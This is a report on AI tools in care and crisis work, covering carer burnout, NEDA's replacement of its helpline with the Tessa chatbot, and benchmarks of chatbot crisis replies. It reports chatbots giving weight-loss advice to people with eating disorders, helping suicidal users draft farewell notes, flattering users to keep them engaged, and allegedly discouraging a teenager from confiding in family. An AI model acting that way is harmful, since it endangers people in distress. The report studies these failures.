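# AI in emotionally demanding care work and its effects on human carers

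## What emotionally demanding work does to carers, and where AI enters it

Emotionally demanding care work means spending much of the day with other people's fear, grief, confusion or anger. The people who do it include crisis-line counsellors, nursing-home staff, social workers, people who look after a relative at home, and agents who handle customer complaints. Organisations in all of these fields have begun to use AI for parts of the work. Chatbots talk to people in distress, software drafts replies or writes up notes, and robots and sensors watch over residents at night. One argument for using these tools is that carers will suffer less. The work can hurt carers in several ways, and a tool may ease one without easing another, so judging that argument requires terms that distinguish them.

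### The kinds of strain and how researchers measure them

Emotional labour means managing one's feelings, and how they show, as part of a job. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book about flight attendants who had to stay warm with rude passengers and bill collectors who had to stay cold with debtors. She distinguished surface acting, where the worker only puts on the expected expression, from deep acting, where the worker tries to feel the emotion. For *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself*, Sim and Choo (2025) interviewed a volunteer in Singapore about supporting people in distress. The volunteer described working through every word three or four times to avoid setting the other person off, and feeling empty afterwards.

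Emotional labour is a demand of the job that can lead to burnout, which is exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. The standard questionnaire for burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, in which respondents mark how often each of 22 statements applies to them, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). It gives three scores and no total. *Nursing Home Work Environment and Burnout Association in Registered Nurses* (DeJonghe, Wynendaele and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which high risk means more than 26 points out of 54 for emotional exhaustion, more than 9 out of 30 for depersonalisation (the inventory's term for detachment), and 33 or fewer out of 48 for personal accomplishment, where lower is worse.

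Secondary traumatic stress consists of trauma symptoms in someone who has only heard about an event from the people it happened to. The psychologist Charles Figley used the term for people whose repeated, close contact with trauma survivors puts them at risk of becoming indirect victims (Acquadro Maran, Dolce and Colombo, 2023, *Secondary traumatic stress*). In principle, even a counsellor with a light workload could develop it after a few distressing calls.

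Compassion fatigue, the wearing down of carers by others' suffering, has a less settled meaning. Figley equated it with secondary traumatic stress, and some researchers still do. *Associations Between Hospice Care Duties and Compassion Fatigue Among Nurses in Korea*, for example, treats the two as the same. More often, the term means burnout and secondary traumatic stress together. Its counterpart is compassion satisfaction, the reward a carer gets from helping.

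The Professional Quality of Life scale, or ProQOL, covers all of these. It has 30 statements about the past 30 days, ten each for compassion satisfaction, burnout and secondary traumatic stress. Researchers convert each raw score to a scale with an average of 50, and call anything above 57 high and anything below 43 low. On the burnout scale, about a quarter of people score above 57 and about a quarter score below 43, according to the form that the US Office for Victims of Crime distributes. A "high" score is therefore high relative to other helpers, and it isn't unusual for 25% of staff in a survey to score high. ProQOL's *Professional Quality of Life Measure* warns against using the scale to diagnose anyone.

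Measured burnout rates depend heavily on the questionnaire. *Mental health status and related factors influencing healthcare workers* pooled studies from the COVID-19 pandemic and found a burnout rate of 47% in the fourteen that used the Maslach inventory and 28% in the two that used the ProQOL. Evidence that a tool reduced burnout should therefore come from the same questionnaire given before and after, and comparing two workplaces that used different questionnaires shows very little. Burnout also overlaps with secondary traumatic stress. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between job burnout and secondary traumatic stress* (2014) found a correlation of .69 between them across 41 studies and 8,256 workers.

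### How strained carers are

The best recent figures for crisis lines come from *Holding the Line* (Sercombe, Devine and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 422 people, most of them volunteers, at 38 Australian helplines. It used a 21-item revision of the ProQOL that gives a single score for compassion fatigue. On this scale, 20.1% scored high for compassion fatigue and 32.5% scored high for compassion satisfaction. On a separate measure of general psychological distress, 30.5% scored high or very high, compared with roughly 10% of the Australian population. The job may not explain all of that gap, since 40% of respondents had at some time had suicidal thoughts, and people with such a history often seek out this work.

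Respondents most often said their well-being had been harmed by clients who expected more than the role allows (44.1%), followed by argumentative clients (41.0%), clients with sexual intentions (40.3%) and conversations that ended in uncertainty (40.3%). An AI that filtered out abusive and sexual contacts would remove a source of harm for many supporters. It could do little about conversations that end in uncertainty, such as when a caller describes a plan to die and then hangs up. People who worked mainly by chat were somewhat more distressed than those who worked by telephone, even after the researchers adjusted for age, experience and other factors. Chat is also the channel where AI is easiest to add.

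In Canada, Lee-Cheong, Alaverdashvili and colleagues (2025), in *Burnout and Professional Quality of Life Amongst Crisis Hotline Responders*, gave the full ProQOL to 136 responders, again mostly volunteers, between November 2021 and May 2022. On secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, 61.8% scored high and nobody scored low. Only 17.6% scored high on burnout, compared with the quarter expected from the norms, so these responders were no more burnt out than other helpers. About half (48.9%) scored high on compassion satisfaction, meaning they found the work unusually rewarding. If that pattern holds outside the pandemic, a tool that saves typing targets burnout, the smaller of the two problems. However, only 22 of the 72 invited centres produced any respondents, and two managers declined because they felt too burnt out to take part.

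Care-home staff show a different profile. Among 819 nurses and nursing assistants in 54 Belgian homes in 2021, DeJonghe and colleagues found 23.4% at high risk of emotional exhaustion, 19.9% at high risk of depersonalisation and 32.2% with a reduced sense of accomplishment. Nearly two-thirds said their home had too few staff and resources. *Burnout among Nursing Home Care Workers* (Geyskens, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used a different instrument, the Burnout Assessment Tool, and found 19.0% of 1,521 workers in 25 Flemish homes at risk. Burnout was higher where the emotional burden was greater, and lower where staffing was better and where workers made more use of their skills.

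The figures for family carers are cruder. In *Caregiving in the US 2025*, a national survey, 64% reported high emotional stress and 45% high physical strain, according to *New Data on Family Caregivers in the US*, a summary by the American palliative-care organisation CAPC. The sample is large, at 6,858 carers according to AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 Million Family Caregivers* (2025), but the carers rated their own stress, and these ratings shouldn't be compared with Maslach scores. Comparisons are even harder for call-centre agents. One ProQOL item is about being unable to recall parts of one's "work with trauma victims", which an agent who handles refunds would struggle to answer. Customer service has no direct counterpart to the crisis-line percentages, so the available evidence is resignations, the tone of conversations and surveys of exhaustion.

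### Targets, supervisors and rewards

Working conditions, as well as callers' distress, wear down crisis counselors. The United States gave its national crisis line a three-digit number, 988, in July 2022, and yearly contacts rose from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the leaders of 159 of the 206 centres, in which 71% of those who answered the question called their centre understaffed and 79% found it hard to keep staff. *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey* (Fichter, 2024) reports a small, unrepresentative survey in which counselors complained about pay, 15-minute caps on some calls, and recovery time. One was allowed 15 minutes of "self-care" breaks a day, but only in separate five-minute blocks.

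New funding for the 988 crisis line brought performance measures. A team led by Theresa Anasti at Washington University in St. Louis interviewed seven managers and 21 counsellors at crisis lines in Missouri about the change. *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (Schoenherr, 2026) reports that morale held up where managers were open about the new metrics, and that counsellors exceeded the recommended call limits when a caller needed longer. Interviews in one state can't show how large the effect is, but they are a reason to be careful with before-and-after comparisons of AI tools. Such tools tend to arrive with new targets and a new dashboard for managers, and either could affect morale by itself. Sometimes the AI does the monitoring itself. Centerstone, which answers 988 calls, uses software that listens to calls and times how long staff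 take to ask the first risk question, according to *Inside Centerstone's strategy to manage high-acuity 988 calls* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

Emotionally demanding work can also benefit carers. Sim and Choo interviewed 20 trained peer supporters in Singapore, people who offer emotional support without being clinicians, many after a crisis of their own. The supporters described better communication skills, more resilience and a sense of purpose. One said that in comforting others "I said things I needed to hear myself". Several treasured a message of thanks, and two had seen someone decide to stay alive, but one found the work "not rewarding at all". These volunteers chose the work and don't represent carers in general, but their accounts show that compassion satisfaction comes largely from seeing a person get better or hearing from them afterwards. If an AI takes over the conversations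 that go well, carers lose some of that satisfaction.

### Four ways of bringing AI in

The arrangements now in use or on trial fall into four types, and they act on different parts of the carer's job.

- AI replaces the worker. The person in distress deals with a machine, and no carer takes part. Whatever strain those contacts caused the carer is gone, and so is the role.
- AI answers first and escalates. A chatbot or voice system takes every contact and passes some of them to a person. This changes the worker's case mix, the proportions of easy, hard and distressing cases in a shift.
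- AI assists. A copilot suggests replies that the worker may send, edit or discard, or a note-taker writes the record afterwards. The worker still hears everything. There is less wording and typing to do and more checking, with the risk of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny.
- AI plays the client in training. Nobody in distress is involved, and any benefit to staff comes later, through skill and confidence on real calls.

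In a second paper from the same interviews, *I'm Not Able to Be There for You*, Sim and Choo (2026) report that the Singapore supporters resisted being replaced by AI, were open to optional drafts and summaries, and could imagine AI handling mild distress if there was a clear route to a human. One supporter put the limit at about three on a ten-point scale of crisis. They worried most about responsibility, because if a suggestion misreads someone, the supporter still has to catch the mistake and answer for it. These are expectations about AI, and they don't show how people fare after months of using it.

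### Relief and deskilling

Two hypotheses recur in the debate. The relief hypothesis is that handing part of the work to AI lowers the strain on carers, because they have less to do, hear fewer distressing things, or get more time to recover. The deskilling hypothesis is that carers who hand over part of the work lose the skills it required or never learn them. Both can be true of the same workplace, and they may be linked if the Flemish finding on skill use means that people burn out faster in jobs that use less of their skill.

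Good evidence that an AI tool relieves carers would be a fall in burnout or secondary traumatic stress, measured by an established questionnaire, among staff who got the tool but not among similar staff who didn't, preferably with the tool assigned at random. Fewer resignations and less sick leave would strengthen the case. Staff saying they feel relieved is weaker evidence. Studies also need to count the people who left. In Australia, compassion fatigue peaked among supporters with three to five years' experience and was somewhat lower after six, and Sercombe and colleagues suspect that the worst affected had left. A survey of the staff who remain a year after an AI system is introduced could show relief for the same reason. Any benefit to staff would also matter little if the people who call for help ended up worse off.

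Deskilling needs a different test, one that removes the AI after some months and compares its users' performance with that of colleagues who never had it. Newcomers need separate study because they may fail to learn what veterans already know. There is some evidence that counsellors learn by taking calls. Matthews and colleagues cite an earlier multi-site study in which counsellors with more weekly call hours, paid or unpaid, engaged callers at imminent risk more collaboratively and sent emergency services without consent less often. But good counsellors may also choose longer hours, and practice with simulated callers might partly make up for taking fewer real calls.

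Case mix complicates the relief hypothesis. Suppose a worker takes 40 equally long contacts a shift, 10 distressing and 30 ordinary. An AI that answers first handles 24 of the ordinary ones. The worker still takes the other 16, of which 10, or 62.5%, are distressing. The employer then decides whether to leave the shift at 16 contacts or refill it from the same stream.

| Arrangement | Contacts per shift | Ordinary | Distressing |
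|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| AI takes 24, no refill | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Refill to 24 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Refill to 40 | 40 | 15 | 25 |

With no refill, the worker hears as much distress as before, and the only benefit is the freed time, three-fifths of the shift. Any refill raises the number of distressing contacts. A full refill takes the number from 10 to 25 and lets four people do the work of ten, which is why an employer might want it. An understaffed service might do the same to reach callers who used to get no answer. The AI performs identically in every row after the first, so whether the worker is better off depends on what the employer does with the freed time. Complaint desks face a similar problem if the AI handles the polite customers and passes the angry ones to a person.

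The harder mix would probably do less harm than the jump from 10 to 25 suggests. Across 38 studies of professionals who treat trauma victims, *Meta-analysis of risk factors for secondary traumatic stress in therapeutic work* found that symptoms rose with the share of trauma cases in the caseload (r = .19) and with their number (r = .16). Both correlations are small, and *Prevalence and predictors of secondary traumatic stress symptoms in health care professionals* lists several studies that found no link with workload. Few of those caseloads can have changed as abruptly as the one in the example, so the studies are only a loose guide to it. In the same meta-analysis, professionals with more support at work had fewer symptoms, a link about as strong as the one with caseload (r = .17), and the link with support from friends and family was stronger (r = .26). An employer who used some of the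 freed time for debriefing after bad calls would have at least as much reason to expect relief as one who only shortened the queue.

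## The eating disorder helpline that replaced its staff with a chatbot

When AI replaces carers outright, none are left whose shifts an employer could refill with harder cases. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, decided to close a helpline that people had staffed for more than 20 years and offer a chatbot, Tessa, in its place. It had to withdraw the chatbot two days before the last of the human service was due to end.

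### The helpline before the closure

NEDA's helpline opened in 1999 and gave information, referrals and support by phone, text and online chat. It had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers at any one time, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. In Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?*, Abbie Harper, one of the paid "helpline associates", said the associates trained and supervised the volunteers, monitored every emergency and took over the conversation if necessary. The helpline could therefore already escalate conversations, but only to a few people.

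The pandemic overloaded this arrangement. Harper wrote that contacts rose by 107% and that those involving suicide, self-harm or child protection nearly tripled, which implies that their share of all contacts grew by a little under half. In 2022 the helpline received 69,718 requests, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*. One volunteer, a 20-year-old student who took her shifts in a college dorm room, described a girl who said she was 11 and suicidal. The girl's parents had told her they didn't believe in eating disorders.

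The service could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply to a message. Staff told WHYY's reporter that they felt overwhelmed, undersupported and increasingly burnt out, and that turnover had risen. Their accounts are not backed by a questionnaire score, but they are consistent with the growth in the workload.

### From the union vote to the withdrawal

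In the summer of 2022 the associates petitioned management for adequate staffing, continuing training and chances of promotion. Harper says they didn't ask for more money. Unhappy with the response, they asked NEDA to recognise a union around Thanksgiving. NEDA refused, so they turned to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections. The NLRB docket, *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), lists five eligible voters, four votes for the Communications Workers of America, none against and one void ballot. The NLRB certified the union on 27 March 2023.

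Four days later NEDA's board chair, Geoff Craddock, told the staff on a call that the helpline would wind down, with a "transition to Tessa" expected around 1 June. NEDA's spokesperson, Sarah Chase, later told Gizmodo that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline", and in June NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that people had conflated two separate decisions. That is hard to accept, because NPR obtained a recording of the call in which Craddock described a transition from one to the other.

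The closure became national news on 24 May. Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had struggled with one since childhood, tried the chatbot. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon began giving her tips on losing weight. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that it told her to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Many dieters would find this advice unremarkable, but Maxwell said that a focus on weight loss feeds an eating disorder.

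*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported Maxwell's account of what followed. NEDA officials called her claims a lie on social media, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. A psychologist, Alexis Conason, reproduced the problem. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA took Tessa down. Maxwell and Conason were both specialists testing the chatbot, so their screenshots show what it could tell a user, but not how many people in distress received such advice or how it affected them.

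### What Tessa was built to do

Tessa began as a course for preventing eating disorders. A team led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, of Washington University in St. Louis, and the psychiatrist C. Barr Taylor, of Stanford, developed it with NEDA funding from 2018. It ran on the platform of X2AI, a company now named Cass. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa took women aged 18 to 30 through an introduction and eight short conversations, about two a week, on subjects such as the thin ideal, critical comments, exercise and bingeing. The researchers wrote the replies in advance, and an algorithm helped the program choose among them by classing what the user typed as positive, negative or unsure.

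The team then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022). It assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or to a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, by 0.20 of a standard deviation at three months and 0.19 at six. This is a small effect. Roughly 58% of the chatbot users improved more than the average woman on the waiting list, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. Overall eating disorder symptoms were also lower in the chatbot group at three months, but not reliably so at six, and the chatbot made no difference to depression or anxiety. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder at six months were about twice as high with the chatbot (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59).

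Chan and colleagues also read the transcripts of 2,409 users and found that Tessa sometimes praised harmful answers. When one prompt asked when users had felt best about their bodies, one user answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. The scripted reply began "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident". Another user, asked for a small healthy eating goal, typed "Don't eat" and was praised for it. The researchers rewrote that reply to thank the user for thinking about the question, but acknowledged that the new wording still did not address the plan not to eat. The review took them at most 60 hours over six months. They advised anyone running such a chatbot to keep reviewing transcripts even after the program was finished, because any later change could introduce new faults.

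### The upgrade

Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had given Tessa an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, which composes new answers, whereas the original program could only select prewritten ones. According to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*, Fitzsimmons-Craft read Maxwell's conversation and thought the AI had generated the diet advice.

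Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have agreed. Chase seems not to have known, since in late May she was still telling Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". But NEDA had received warnings. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from the head of another eating disorder charity, whom Tessa had urged to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack". Rauws blamed the script for that advice, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written any such line. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA told Cass the generative feature had given an answer outside its guidelines. Thompson said she didn't know what he was referring to. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen the new feature go wrong well before Maxwell did.

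*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it contained an AI algorithm from the start, and cites its inappropriate replies as evidence. The paper seems mistaken about what caused those replies. The one it quotes, which congratulated a user on their "great qualities" after they had said they hated their appearance and had no friends, was a fixed line, and Chan and colleagues used the algorithm to correct it. A scripted reply can do harm without AI because it is sent regardless of what the person has just written.

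### Why the trial couldn't justify closing a helpline

The trial would have been poor evidence for NEDA's plan even if Cass had changed nothing. Tessa's developers tested the chatbot only on women who didn't yet have an eating disorder. They turned away women who had even a mild one and gave them a list of places to find help, which included NEDA's helpline.

The trial also compared Tessa only with a waiting list, where women got no programme. It therefore showed that Tessa was better than nothing at preventing illness, but not whether it was as good as a volunteer. The little evidence on that question favoured people. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study of the web course on which they based Tessa, in which participants did better with some guidance and encouragement from a human moderator.

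Tessa taught a course and set the subject of every conversation, whereas people contact a helpline with a question or crisis of their own. The original program answered unexpected questions with a stock reply that it had no good answer, then returned to its script. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer who tried Tessa after hearing about the closure, asked it questions she knew callers ask and got unrelated links. Gizmodo's reporter typed "I hate my body" and "I want to be thin so badly" and got no response. A message about self-harm did prompt a question about suicide, but the reporter replied by asking why Tessa had ignored the earlier messages. Tessa processed this as a no, replied "That is good to hear" and started again from its introduction.

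A volunteer with a suicidal caller could bring in an associate, but nobody followed Tessa's conversations live, so nobody could take over. Fitzsimmons-Craft herself told NPR that Tessa was not "a listening ear, maybe like the helpline was".

Today's chatbots converse far better than Tessa could, but that does not show that they handle a crisis well. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a trial of a generative chatbot whose participants included adults at elevated risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell more among people who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list, but this again does not show how the chatbot compares with a person. Diet advice from chatbots remains a hazard, according to Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026) in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*. Researchers at Washington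 University are adapting their prevention chatbot for teenagers, and the entry on the trial-listing site TrialX still excludes anyone who has an eating disorder.

### Liability or retaliation

NEDA's leaders denied that the union had anything to do with the closure. They told volunteers by email that NEDA now counted as a mandated reporter, legally required to report things such as child abuse and suicidality. They wrote that this had changed its training and daily work and raised its insurance premiums, and that NEDA was a referral centre, not a crisis line. Lauren Smolar, a vice president, said that the volunteers had no crisis training, that people in crisis should contact the 988 line, and that a wait of a week or more was "frankly unacceptable".

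The staff called it union busting, and the timing supported this, since the surge in contacts was three years old and the notice came four days after certification. The associates had also asked NEDA to fix two of the problems Smolar cited, untrained volunteers and long waits, with more staff and training. But more staff would not have removed the reporting duty or necessarily lowered the premiums, and a small charity might reasonably have decided that it could not take that risk. Liability is therefore a plausible reason for closing the helpline, but a weaker one for sending the same people to a chatbot, because some of them would have been suicidal too.

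No judge or agency settled the question. The union filed a charge on 3 April alleging unlawful discharge and refusal to bargain, and the NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) records that the agency approved its withdrawal on 31 May, the day after Tessa was taken offline. The agency approved the withdrawal of a separate charge, filed by an individual over discipline, on the same day, according to a second NLRB docket titled *NEDA* (2023). Neither docket gives a reason. Complainants may withdraw because they have settled or because they expect to lose, so the withdrawals aren't evidence for either side. CWA reported that the same union has since won protections against AI in a contract at another hotline.

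### What became of the carers and the callers

The end of the distressing calls should not be counted as relief for the associates, because losing a job is a strain of its own and they had wanted to address the burnout with more colleagues and better training. They were also open to technology. Harper wrote that they could think of many ways it might help them on the helpline, and Fischetti wondered why NEDA couldn't have both a chatbot to screen people around the clock and a human line for support.

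The volunteers lost work that many of them valued. Many had recovered from an eating disorder and could draw on that experience with callers. One, Nicole Rivers, recalled reassuring an 11-year-old in Greece that her illness was not her fault, and helping her work out how to explain it to her parents. NEDA offered the volunteers other roles, including testing Tessa, but none involved supporting people one to one. The closure also ended a route from volunteering into paid work, which three of the four associates in Harper's group had taken. NEDA disbanded the service in which helpline workers used their skills and taught them to newcomers, so this was not the loss of skill through reliance on a machine that the deskilling hypothesis describes.

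NEDA has not brought back the helpline or Tessa. In October 2026 the menus on its home page offered a screening test, a treatment finder and a resource centre. NEDA's *Get Help* lists the phone lines of three other organisations, along with 988 and Crisis Text Line for emergencies. One of the three, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, offers free phone support from a therapist, according to UNC's *National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)*. Another, ANAD, takes calls for 60 hours a week, compared with the 46 NEDA used to list for its own phone line. Trained volunteers answer ANAD's calls, according to Find Helpline's *ANAD Eating Disorders Helpline*, so volunteers at another charity now do some of the work that NEDA judged too risky for its own volunteers.

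## Chatbots as the first contact in a crisis, and the handover to a person

NEDA chose a chatbot to stand in for its helpline, but most people who tell a chatbot that they want to die are using one that nobody chose for that role, such as OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

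More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), based on data OpenAI released in autumn 2025. That is at least one in 800 of the 800 million weekly users reported by Techlomedia (2026). The US crisis line, 988, received about 125,000 contacts a week in 2024. The ChatGPT figure is roughly eight times as large, although the two aren't directly comparable, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and people also contact 988 about troubles other than suicide. Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*, reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. Some of the others may have no one to turn to except a chatbot.

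A chatbot that is the first contact in a crisis can miss the risk, detect it but respond badly, or respond well but still leave the person without human help. Tests of current models give different results for detection, response and handover, so a single "safety score" hides most of the important information.

### What current models do when a user mentions suicide

In October, TIME reported on new research that measured detection and referral separately (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The research, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), came from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations, covering 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, psychosis and the aftermath of a suicide attempt. The user sends one message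 in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the rest.

Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do, and a clinician weighted the items by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own. The researchers ran 25 models three times each. A panel of three language models decided by majority vote whether the last reply in each conversation met each item. At least one of the three was also among the 25 models tested. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with individual clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with each other.

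The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted items, the median model 71.4% and the worst 41.2%. Example answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the list, so this doesn't show how a counsellor would score on shift. Scores for separate parts of the task varied much more.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model on that item |
|---|---|---|
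| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give concrete routes to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row deserves little weight because the drafting software put a disclaimer item in every list, and clinicians agreed poorly on whether replies met it. In the other rows, the models are good at avoiding harm and fairly good at sounding kind, but much weaker at calming a situation down.

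In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinician had asked for. News reports picked up this figure, but the finding is weaker than TIME's headline suggests. When the researchers read 200 of these failures, they found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The usual fault was an incomplete or generic referral. The other 5.5% offered no route, which works out at about 2% of the conversations in which the model fully recognised the crisis. However, 18% of the 200 had no route in the final reply, sometimes because the model had mentioned one earlier and then dropped it.

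The models also met every recognition item in only about two-thirds of the conversations, a weaker result than TIME's phrase "good at spotting distress" implies. Some of the shortfall may be a matter of taste, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can acknowledge it implicitly. More worryingly, the replies hardly improved as the danger grew, with an average score of 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on the plan.

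The models may be able to do better. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them their own deficient reply beside one that met the missing item. The models could usually identify the better reply when shown the item, but tended to prefer their own without it. When asked to explain the choice, they defended leaving out a route to help in 39.4% of cases. Developers may have trained them to a different standard from the clinicians', which is itself open to dispute. Longer replies scored higher, and adjusting for length moves Muse Spark 1.2 from first place to seventh. Its median reply was 747 words, which is a lot to read for someone in acute distress.

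A second test, by the non-profit Transluce, used more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make these users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), leading models were far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide explicitly. But most would still help write a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious, and some did so in the same reply that urged the user to seek support.

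The company Mpathic ran a smaller test with longer conversations, using 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns that 50 clinicians had designed. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, and did worse on eating disorders, where they missed subtle but critical clues. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* also reports that companies had better safeguards for suicide and self-harm but had not extended them to most other conditions, including eating disorders. People who would once have called NEDA's helpline are therefore among those general chatbots serve worst.

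Models seem to do worse in longer conversations. In DistressBench, they averaged 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer exchanges, although the longer ones may simply have been more difficult. In the same study, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattery or agreement that kept the user engaged. The testers were trying to provoke failures, so this result doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter them.

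All of these tests used simulated users, so they can show whether a model gave the right phone number, but not whether a person in crisis would call it or what would happen on the call.

### Compassion in writing

Models also do well on other measures of compassion. A 2025 paper in *Communications Psychology*, "Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans", compared written replies from AI with replies from trained crisis responders. According to Tobin (2025) in *Therapists React to Study*, evaluators generally rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even after the researchers told them which replies came from a machine.

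Tiredness limits how much compassion the staff of a crisis service can offer, whereas an AI can write its fiftieth warm reply as easily as its first. If wording sympathetic messages exhausts staff, an AI could take over some of that work without making the messages worse for the reader, and it might improve them.

But the raters were third parties who judged single written replies. They weren't in distress and couldn't continue the conversation, and nobody checked whether a reply helped. Carrie Torn, one of the therapists Tobin interviewed, pointed out that the study measured compassion in written language, where AI has an obvious advantage. Another, Alex Penrod, noted that people convey much of their empathy through faces and gestures. A crisis counsellor on the telephone can't use either, but can use their voice and well-timed silence.

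DistressBench gives a stronger reason for caution, because several models passed more than 85% of its compassion items but fewer than half of its de-escalation items. Raters asked only about compassion would probably score these models' replies highly. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can write a kind message, but no evidence that it can do a crisis responder's job.

### The Raine lawsuit

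Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Their central allegation, as reported by Fortune (2025), is that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold, and that ChatGPT discouraged him from sharing his thoughts with his family. The centre advised the family's legal team, so this is one side's account. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had the means to block such conversations and used them to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

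OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

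Both accounts of the messages could be accurate. Software can flag a conversation repeatedly, and a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times, without anyone reading a word of it. By OpenAI's own figures, the chatbot made many referrals. But neither side describes a handover, in which a particular person learns that someone is in danger and acts on it. Ending the conversations, as the family argues OpenAI should have done, would not by itself have brought in such a person either.

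The courts haven't settled any of this. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, and *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine's among them. On 4 August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company in October over a range of alleged illegal conduct. Some legislatures have begun to require chatbots to have a crisis protocol.

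### ChatGPT's trusted contact

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began to offer adults a form of handover called Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works.

1. The user opens the settings of a personal account and names one adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role and has one week to accept. They don't need a ChatGPT account. If they decline or don't answer, the feature stays off until the user finds someone else.
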